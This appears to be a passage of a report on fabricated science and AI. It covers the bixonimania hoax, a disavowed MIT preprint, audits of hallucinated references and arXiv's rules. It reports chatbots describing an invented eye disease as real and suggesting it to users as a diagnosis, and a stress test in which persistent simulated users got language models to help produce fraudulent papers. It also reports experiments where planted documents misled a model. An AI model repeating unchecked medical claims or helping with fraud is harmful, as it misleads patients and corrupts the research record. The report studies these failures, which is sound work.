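| Condition | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Records only | 81 |
| Records and one false summary | 12 |
| The same, with a general instruction to verify | 28 |
| The same, with an instruction to check summaries against records | 67 |
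| The same, with a requirement to cite at least two records | 64 |
| All the relevant records supplied at once, with the false summary | 91 |

The model could nearly always work out the answer once it had the records, so its main problem was stopping before it had collected and compared them. It gave more than twice as many correct answers with the two specific instructions as with the general one. The specific instructions benefit from hindsight, since they warn about exactly the kind of document planted in the test. But someone checking a paper can ask for records, such as a trial's patient-level data, without knowing what is wrong with the paper. Some records are not online, so a model that can only search may have to report that it could not check them.

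The most useful searches are for something that should exist if the paper is genuine. If Gaussian 23 had the new keyword, the program's manual would list it. Suppose that a manual covers 99% of real keywords and no invented ones. A missing entry then multiplies the odds of fabrication by 100 (1/0.01). If half of all genuine but obscure findings leave no trace elsewhere on the web, failing to find a trace only doubles the odds (1/0.5). Zhu and colleagues applied a similar rule when they checked their 100 false conclusions by hand. They accepted that something did not exist only if it was missing from an authoritative record that should have been complete, not just because a web search failed to find it. The model verifiers used a looser standard and treated finding no support as enough.

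The same reasoning applies to other records of a paper, such as its page on the journal's website or, for a recent trial, a registration from before the first patient joined. A missing record is stronger evidence that a paper is fabricated than an existing record is that it is genuine, because a forger can register a trial that never takes place, and Google Scholar lists some fabricated papers.

An empty result also means little if the search was poor. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saglain (2026) had two models check biomedical claims using PubMed. A single search with the claim itself as the query found the right paper for only 6% of claims. When Saglain gave the models the right abstracts, they judged 79% to 86% of the claims correctly, 17 to 24 points more than when they searched for themselves. The agents that wrote their own queries used less than half of the searches available to them.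 A model that reports finding no sign of a study should therefore list what it searched for and where, so that readers can judge whether the search would have found a genuine study.

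## Cases from the field: an invented eye disease and a disavowed economics paper

The fabricated documents in MisKnow-Agent never went online, so they could mislead only the systems under test. In spring 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, put papers about an invented eye disease on the open web, where any chatbot or researcher could find them. The papers had absurd credibility markers. In December 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted an economics paper with excellent credibility markers, and it drew wide attention before MIT disavowed it in May 2025.

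### An invented disease on a preprint server

Osmanovic Thunström had noticed that few of her students knew where a language model's training data comes from. She wanted an example she could trace from start to finish, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her team invented bixonimania, a disease in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. It also consulted physicians and patients about how to limit the harm.

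In March 2024 the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium. Two papers followed on Preprints.org, a server for work that has not been peer reviewed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April and reports a program that recognises the disease in photographs with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 6 May and reports a randomised trial in which four weeks of exposure to a special lamp increased eyelid pigmentation by 15%. Osmanovic Thunström expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out of language models.

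The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The author's employer, Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, does not exist, and neither does the city. The disease's name is also a clue, because doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry. The table lists some other clues by where they appear.

| Part of the paper | Machine-learning preprint | Trial preprint |
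|---|---|---|
| Title | Nothing beyond the disease's name | An "r-BS design" |
| Abstract | "Blue light" with the wrong wavelengths | The same, and skin types "Q and Z" |
| Methods | A dataset of "fictional individuals" | "Fifty made-up individuals" |
| Results | "this entire paper is made up" | More "made-up individuals" |
| Funding | The Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, for "advanced trickery" | The same |
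| Thanks | A professor at Starfleet Academy with a lab on the USS Enterprise | Two characters from the television comedy *Silicon Valley* |
| References | One labelled "Fictional Reference" | Two from 2023 with "Bixonimania" in the title, before the team had coined the word |

Anyone who read either paper in full would have known it was a joke. But neither abstract contains a plain admission, and the most explicit sentence is in the results section of the machine-learning preprint. To detect the joke from the titles and abstracts alone, a person or program would have had to notice that something was wrong with the science.

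### Flaws that remain without the jokes

Both papers would fail a careful reading even without their jokes. They define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which covers green to red, while blue light is roughly 450 to 500 nanometres. Fitzpatrick skin types run from I to VI, so there is no type Q or Z. A model could catch both errors from the abstracts alone, using only what it learned in training.

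The trial also contradicts itself. Its abstract describes 50 participants divided into two groups, but its tables list 50 people in each group. The researchers supposedly excluded anyone with an existing condition affecting pigmentation around the eyes, yet the exposure group rated its own pigmentation at an average of 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 before the trial began. That average then rose by 3 points to 10, which is possible only if every participant in the group gave the maximum score.

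One of the p-values is wrong too. The exposure group has a mean age of 32.5 years with a standard deviation of 7.2, and the control group has a mean of 31.8 with a standard deviation of 6.8. For 50 people per group:

standard error = √(7.2²/50 + 6.8²/50) = 1.40

t = (32.5 − 31.8) / 1.40 = 0.50

A t of 0.50 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.62, but the table gives 0.52, and rounding cannot explain the difference. Honest papers contain mistakes like this, so it would mean little by itself, but together with the other contradictions it would give a model without search good reason to reject the paper.

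### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises the chatbot answers that Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Nature* on 7 April 2026. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* includes the later answers below, also from *Nature*. These accounts name the chatbots but not the model versions.

| Date | Chatbot | Answer |
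|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft Copilot | "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition" |
| April 2024 | Google Gemini | "a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light" |
| April 2024 | ChatGPT | Told users whether their symptoms might be bixonimania |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT | "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" |
| A few days later | ChatGPT | Described the disease as real |

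The search engine Perplexity also treated bixonimania as real. OpenAI told *Nature* that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information, but the two ChatGPT answers from 2026 are too few to show whether it had. They might differ by chance or because ChatGPT searched the web for only one of them, as with its contradictory answers about the capture of Maduro.

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described pink eyelids, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. So the invented disease came up when a user's description closely matched the papers, which is also how a model would find a real rare disease.

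Nobody knows how many users received a bixonimania diagnosis. In May 2026 a viral social media thread put the number at 40 million, but the newsletter AI Central, in *Bixonimania*, traces that figure to OpenAI's unrelated estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day.

### How the claim could have reached them

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the answers to training data, particularly Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers use. This could explain the later answers but not the earliest ones. The machine-learning preprint was online for only the last five days of April 2024, and the trial appeared in May. Developers finish training a model well before they release it, so a chatbot answering in April cannot have learned about the disease from either preprint during training.

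The answers more likely came from a web search, which could have returned the blog posts from March or, in those last few days, the machine-learning preprint. The question itself could also explain them. According to Smithsonian magazine, some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, and a model may describe an unfamiliar disease simply because the user seems to believe in it. Gemini named the cause that the team had invented, so it had probably found one of the team's texts, unless the question mentioned blue light. Asking the same chatbots about another invented disease that had never appeared online would have helped to separate these explanations.

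Nothing indicates that any chatbot had the full text of a preprint when it answered. The case is therefore strong evidence that chatbots repeated a medical claim without checking its source, but weak evidence about whether they can recognise a fake paper they have read. It is consistent with controlled experiments on authority cues, where models favoured claims from named sources, and on planted documents, where a single paper often changed an agent's report. Unlike those experiments, it can't show how often chatbots repeat such claims, because only a handful of example answers were published.

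Nobody appears to have published the result of giving a model the whole preprint and asking whether the study is genuine. Most current models would probably pass, since the text contains an admission that the study is fabricated. Even GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, marked down the two retraction notices that Thelwall and colleagues accidentally gave it.

A harder test would remove the jokes and leave the wrong wavelengths and the impossible ratings. It would also need a model trained before *Nature*'s report and run without search, because a newer model's training data may identify bixonimania as a hoax.

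### From the preprint to a medical journal

The trial preprint also misled people. On 27 November 2024 the medical journal *Cureus* published Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles under the eyes, at a hospital in Mullana, India. Patients with severe cases reported more screen time than those with mild ones. Just after discussing this link, the authors described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They added that research on the mechanism was under way and cited the trial preprint.

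A reference checker would have passed this citation. The authors, title, year and link all match a real document, and only someone who opened it would have found its "made-up individuals". The statement that the entire paper is made up is in the other preprint, so even someone who read the whole trial would not have seen it. The reference list contained two clues, the lead author's name and the "r-BS design" in the title, but the name means nothing to most readers of English and the abbreviation looks like a technical term.

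AI Central's *Bixonimania* argues that nobody at any stage read the source, and reports Osmanovic Thunström's explanation that researchers let AI tools compile their citations and didn't check them. That may be what happened here, but the article doesn't show it. Authors copied references from abstracts and from one another's papers long before chatbots, and the trial's abstract has no joke that a hurried reader would be sure to notice.

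After the article was published, a chatbot could find the disease in a peer-reviewed journal as well as on a preprint server. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made models treat the disease as more credible. The effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. The article's one sentence on bixonimania contains no new evidence, so a model that treated it as confirmation would have counted the same source twice.

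*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication and only after *Nature* contacted the journal. According to Tangermann, the notice cites "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". That wording gives no reason to think that the 250 patients were invented.

Preprints.org withdrew the trial on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature*'s report. The notice on Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* cites "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server has since taken down both papers. Several chatbots began correcting their answers after the report. A chatbot that searches the web could now find articles about the hoax, so it could give the right answer without being any better at judging papers.

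### The MIT preprint on AI in materials research

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, the preprint that MIT later disavowed, appeared on arXiv in December 2024. Its only author was a second-year doctoral student. It describes a large, unnamed company that gave about a thousand of its scientists a machine-learning tool for generating new materials. The tool supposedly led them to discover 44% more materials and raised the productivity of the top tenth of scientists by 81%.

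The economics paper looked unusually credible. Its author, a student at MIT, thanked Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, in the acknowledgements, and Acemoglu also promoted the work. The paper reported a large sample, precise effects, and the statistical tests that economists expect. The student had also submitted it to a leading economics journal, whose referees had apparently asked for revisions.

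*The Atlantic*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *Nature*'s news section all reported the findings. Within about five months, other researchers had cited the preprint dozens of times. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours used it to argue that artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2030. At least one expert, a physicist who works on computational materials science, read the paper and accepted its results.

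Then someone with a background in that field noticed serious problems and took them to Acemoglu, who raised them with MIT. The university reviewed the paper confidentially and announced in May 2025 that it "has no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and none in "the veracity of the research". It wanted the preprint removed from arXiv and said the author was no longer at MIT. It did not disclose the outcome of the review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy.

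MIT disavowed the preprint without saying whether anyone invented the data or whether the experiment took place in some form. Fabrication is therefore not established, though the results are unusable either way.

### Which doubts were visible in the text

After the announcement, critics with a scientific background reread the preprint and listed what they found suspicious. The table sorts their doubts by what a reader would need in order to raise them, and gives an innocent explanation for each.

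| Doubt | What a reader needs | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every measure of success gave a clear, significant result | The text | A large effect in a large sample |
| The paper compares the similarity of materials, a difficult technique, with few details | The text and some materials science | An economist summarising specialists' work |
| One tool generates ceramics, glasses and polymers alike | Materials science | A simplified description of several tools |
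| Few companies are large and varied enough to fit the description | Knowledge of the industry | The company is one of those few |
| The experiment began in 2020, years before the student's doctorate | The author's career | The company shared old data |
| A study this ambitious has a single, very junior author | The title page and the author's career | An arrangement made through a personal contact |

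A model without search could have raised the first four doubts, and the last two if someone had told it about the author. It could not have ruled out the innocent explanations. Thelwall found that offline models report errors in nearly any article, so a warning from one would not have stood out at the time.

The doubts were useful because they led someone to ask MIT, which, unlike readers of the preprint, could question the author and ask where the data came from. Without the materials scientist's reading, MIT might have had no reason to start a review.

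### Where outside checks would have helped

Almost any outside check would have shown that bixonimania was invented. The university is missing from every list of universities, the funders are fictional, and a publication index has no record of the earlier studies of the disease. A search agent would have needed to look up only one of these details. The chatbots could have avoided the error by routinely looking up sources before repeating medical claims, which takes no special skill at detecting fraud.

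The same checks would have made the MIT preprint look more credible. The affiliation was genuine, Acemoglu had supported the work, and the paper was under review at a journal. An agent that searched for the findings in early 2025 would have found reports in respected newspapers and magazines, all based on the preprint. It would have been more useful to find out which company it was, whether it had run the experiment and who held the records, but a web search could not answer those questions because the company was anonymous. Companies often ask researchers not to name them, so anonymity is only weak evidence against a paper. Still, it leaves a reader to trust the author or find someone who can see the data.

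The date of the search matters in both cases. From May 2025, a search for the MIT preprint could return the university's statement, and from April 2026, a search for bixonimania could return *Nature*'s report. An agent that judges either paper correctly today may only be repeating what people have already found out. The same agent with the same instructions might have endorsed both papers before those dates.

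MIT disavowed its student's preprint after about five months, whereas the trial preprint stayed online for 23 months despite being far easier to recognise as a fake. The most likely reason is that more people read the student's preprint closely. Journalists, economists and materials scientists all had reasons to study a paper about how AI affects research, while few people had any reason to read a short report on pink eyelids. Those who cited the report may have read only the abstract.

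## Audits of the published literature: how common fabrication is and what human reviewers miss

Bixonimania and the MIT preprint show how widely an unsound paper can spread before anyone stops it, but not how common such papers are. Their frequency matters to anyone using a detector, because most flags are false alarms when fakes are rare. Most large audits have counted hallucinated references, since a program can check whether a cited paper exists but not whether a study's patients do. A paper with an invented reference may still describe real research, so these counts don't show how many papers are fabricated.

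### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, the social science server SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. The audit had four steps:

1. The program searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them.
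2. GPT-4o-mini removed entries that were not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The program looked for the rest in Google Scholar. It accepted a title if Google Scholar had a matching record or showed that several papers had cited it.
4. The team compared the unmatched rate with its level before late 2022, which had been stable, and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

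The last step means that the audit estimates a total without declaring any particular reference fake.

| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues' figure of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 is partly a projection, because they extended these trends to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team apparently scaled up from its 10% sample.

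The team calls the estimate conservative because it ignores real titles with wrong authors or dates. The Google Scholar step also accepts an invented title that several papers have copied, and the team found a growing number of such entries. But the excess includes anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as more citations of unindexed reports. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate of hallucinated references rose with the estimated use of language models in abstracts (r = 0.44), which supports the team's interpretation.

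Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references. The share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. But the share with no match for at least half their references rose by less than 0.2 points in every collection except SSRN, where it rose by 2. This pattern suggests that many authors accepted a few chatbot suggestions without checking them, and gives little reason to think that the research itself was invented.

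### A stricter audit of biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published the other large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked PubMed Central's open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference with a PubMed identifier, a program compared the citation with the record under that identifier. It filtered the mismatches in several steps, then searched four databases for those that remained. A reference found in none of them counted as fabricated, and a real work with the wrong identifier counted as an error. The team also used AI to tell fabrications from harmless differences such as abbreviated titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says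 analysis* (2026).

The program checked 97.1 million references and classified 4,046 as fabricated, spread across 2,810 papers. In 2023, about 1 in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference. This rose to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 between 1 January and 18 February 2026. The rate was 57% higher for review articles than for other papers. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references.

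The same two people were core authors on 11 papers published in one surgical journal in 2025. Together, these papers contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects ranging from gene editing to gut bacteria. The audit team considers this pattern consistent with a paper mill. But the audit could not determine the cause of any fabricated reference, as Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out.

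The program had a precision of 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real. If those errors were spread evenly over the period, they would add about 1.5 references per 10,000 papers to the published rate. That rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, so errors could account for over a third of the 2023 figure but under 3% of the 2026 figure. In that case, the true increase would be steeper than the published one.

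### Why the two audits disagree

Both audits covered PubMed Central, but they found very different rates of fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of the references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27% for August 2025, about 20 times as high.

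Much of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. They excluded the 23% that had no PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented work has no identifier of its own, so the program could check a fake reference only if it carried a made-up identifier or one belonging to another article. The team also measured how many of the program's flags were correct, but not how many fakes the program missed. Their figure is therefore best read as a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues' figure may be too high or too low.

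Even Kim and colleagues' best automatic checker would be wrong in most of its flags at either rate. If 2% of references were fake, 35% of its flags would be correct, but at arXiv's rate of 0.39%, fewer than 10% would be.

### What reviewers and moderators let through

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed the 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS 2025 on which Neralla and colleagues later tested their checker. GPTZero had scanned 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers and found the references in 53 of them, or 1.1%. Of those 53 papers, 49 had one or two fabricated references and one had 13. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Two of the references were visibly unfinished, including one that listed its author as "Firstname Lastname".

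The librarian Aaron Tay summarises two other audits of computer science conferences, which give similar figures. Xu and colleagues found invalid citations in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from leading AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. The other audit found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, almost all from 2025.

Ansari argues that the fake NeurIPS references escaped notice because each combined several kinds of deception, such as a plausible title and a working link to an unrelated paper. But Ansari, who classified the references alone, gave each one both a primary and a secondary category, so the method guaranteed that 100% of them would show more than one kind. A simpler explanation is that few reviewers look references up.

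GPTZero scanned only accepted NeurIPS papers, so its data also leave out any papers that were rejected after a reviewer spotted a fake reference. Zhao and colleagues could study rejected papers too, because arXiv gave them 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had turned down. By August 2025, hallucinated references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted manuscripts. The moderators don't check reference lists systematically, so they were probably reacting to other faults in the same papers. The team estimates that 78.8% of the non-existent references still got past them.

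Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had the lowest rate and the least influential tenth had the highest, but the journals in between showed no clear trend.

These figures measure how often people overlook a fake reference during ordinary review. Nobody has a comparable figure for fabricated papers, because that would require knowing which submissions were fabricated, including those that journals rejected.

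### How 17% became 0.14%

Auditors can also mistake their own errors for fabrication. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of language-model research led to no existing work. After a reader asked how that number fitted the paper's breakdown of the failures, İlter rechecked the data. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, came out in November and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

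The first program had read the citations from PDF files. When the space after a DOI disappeared during extraction, the program treated the next words as part of the DOI, and the lookup failed. Lost spaces also garbled titles, so searches for them found nothing. None of the 939 citations that the program called phantoms was fabricated. Of these, 208 matched no reference in the papers' source files and were probably scraps of tables and captions. The second audit automatically confirmed another 652 as real works. The first program had also extracted no citations from 16 of the surveys, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated citations.

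For the second audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and separated those that were not found from those that could not be checked. He then reviewed 326 doubtful cases with help from Claude, but no second person checked the verdicts. Nine of the 13 fakes mixed details of real papers with invented details, and two of those nine gave the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted.

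Much smaller errors than those in the first version can still ruin an estimate when fakes are rare. The share of references that a checker flags is:

flagged share = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

If 0.14% of references are fake, a checker that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine references will flag 0.0014 × 0.90 + 0.9986 × 0.01, or 1.1% of all references. That is eight times the true rate, and almost nine in ten of the flagged references are genuine. If 10% of references were fake, the same checker would flag 9.9%, which is almost exactly right. Zhao and colleagues corrected for false alarms by subtracting the rate from before 2023, which works as long as the frequency of false alarms hasn't changed.

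### Suspicious papers on Google Scholar

Fabricated papers are harder to count because no index lists the studies that took place. An early attempt, *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024), searched for two phrases that ChatGPT often used at the time, including "as of my last knowledge update", and found 227 papers. In 139, chatbot use was undisclosed and appeared deceptive. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main citation indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, and the rest were student papers and working papers. Many had already spread; the 20 on health, for example, were available at 46 web addresses.

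The team calls these papers "GPT-fabricated" because a chatbot wrote at least some of the text, but it did not establish whether the data were invented. The study also gives no base rate, because the team did not count how many papers it searched and could find only those whose authors had carelessly left such a phrase in. The result does show that a listing in Google Scholar is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

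### A quarter of a million flagged cancer papers

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, tried to measure the output of paper mills. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and an equal number of controls. In a separate test, it caught 87% of 3,094 suspected paper-mill papers and wrongly flagged 1% of 3,100 controls. In a smaller test, it wrongly flagged 4%. It then flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

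Rearranging the earlier formula turns the flagged share into an estimate of the base rate:

base rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

With the unrounded error rates from the two tests, this gives 10.4% and 6.7%. Scancar and colleagues use the smaller test's higher false positive rate to estimate that about 30% of the flags would be false if the true rate were 10%. These estimates assume that the program wrongly flags ordinary genuine cancer papers as often as it flagged the controls. The controls came from four leading journals or from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and those in the training data also included some highly cited Taiwanese papers. A false positive rate of 9.87% on ordinary genuine papers could have produced the same total with no paper-mill papers in the collection.

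Two results make such a high error rate less likely. The program flagged few papers from the early 2000s, although writing styles and research topics have changed since then. It also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which other researchers had found problems such as wrong gene sequences or misidentified cell lines, even though it had no information about those problems.

The uncertainty is greatest for China, where the program flagged 36% of cancer papers, compared with 2% in the United States. The tests included too few ordinary Chinese papers to show how often the program wrongly flags them. Scancar and colleagues argue that it does not simply react to Chinese authors' style, because 90% of the paper-mill papers it missed were Chinese. But about 90% of all the paper-mill papers in the tests must have been Chinese, because Chinese papers made up 47% of the test sets and half of the papers in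 those sets were controls, few of them Chinese. The missed papers were therefore typical of the paper-mill papers tested.

A flag means that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of retracted paper-mill papers. The team describes it as "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct". An honest author may have borrowed the wording, and an unflagged paper may come from a mill with a newer template. The flagged share fell slightly after 2022, which could mean that mills had switched to AI-written text, that publishers were blocking more mill papers, or that PubMed had not yet listed all recent papers.

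Other estimates vary widely too. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate that 3% of all articles in biology and medicine come from paper mills. They also cite reports that mills produced between 2% and 46% of submissions to individual journals.

### How readily models help to produce fakes

In January 2026, Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, posted the results of a test of whether 13 language models would help people submit fraudulent or worthless papers. The requests ranged from naive curiosity to deliberate fraud, and a language model judged the answers. According to Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. When the simulated user continued the conversation with simple replies, every model eventually complied with at least some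 requests or gave useful information. The Claude models resisted most, and the Grok models and early GPT versions resisted least.

Claude Code, an Anthropic product, designed and ran most of the test, which ranked Anthropic's models first. Anthropic also ran a similar test with a stricter criterion, counting only answers that contained material someone could use for fraud. Claude Opus 4.6 produced such material about 1% of the time and Grok-3 more than 30%.

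A model's refusal would stop only a forger who admits to the plan. A forger can instead claim the numbers are real and ask for help writing them up, just as an honest author would. The model then has no more information than a closed-book reviewer.

### What arXiv and publishers now require

Since May 2026, authors have risked a year's suspension from arXiv if a submission shows that they did not check a language model's output. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the standard is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include hallucinated references and notes left by the model, such as an instruction to fill in an experiment's real numbers. Such an instruction is also one of the few things in a text that directly suggest the reported results are invented. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible. Tay writes that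 after the suspension, authors may submit only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted, but Sigurðsson says arXiv asks for this only in some cases and typically stops after three such papers.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts support the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale. The rule also works only against careless forgers, since those who cite real works and delete the model's notes don't leave the evidence it requires.

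Journals hold authors responsible for their references too, but they have been slow to act on fake ones. At the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one team member works. The audit team wants publishers to verify every reference before peer review and to screen articles they have already published. Some publishers have retracted the worst cases. Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, according to Tay. Three journals from one major publisher also use Scancar and colleagues' program to screen cancer manuscripts. Their editors never reject a paper because of a flag alone, and they don't tell authors about flags, so that paper mills can't adapt their templates.

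arXiv has also begun to limit volume. Submissions doubled in two years and moderators were struggling to keep up, as Gault (2026) reports. Since 1 October 2026, each author may submit at most two papers a month, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). arXiv still received 42,000 new papers that month, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) found. The limit restrains someone who posts a paper every week, but a paper mill can spread its output over hundreds of customers who each submit one.
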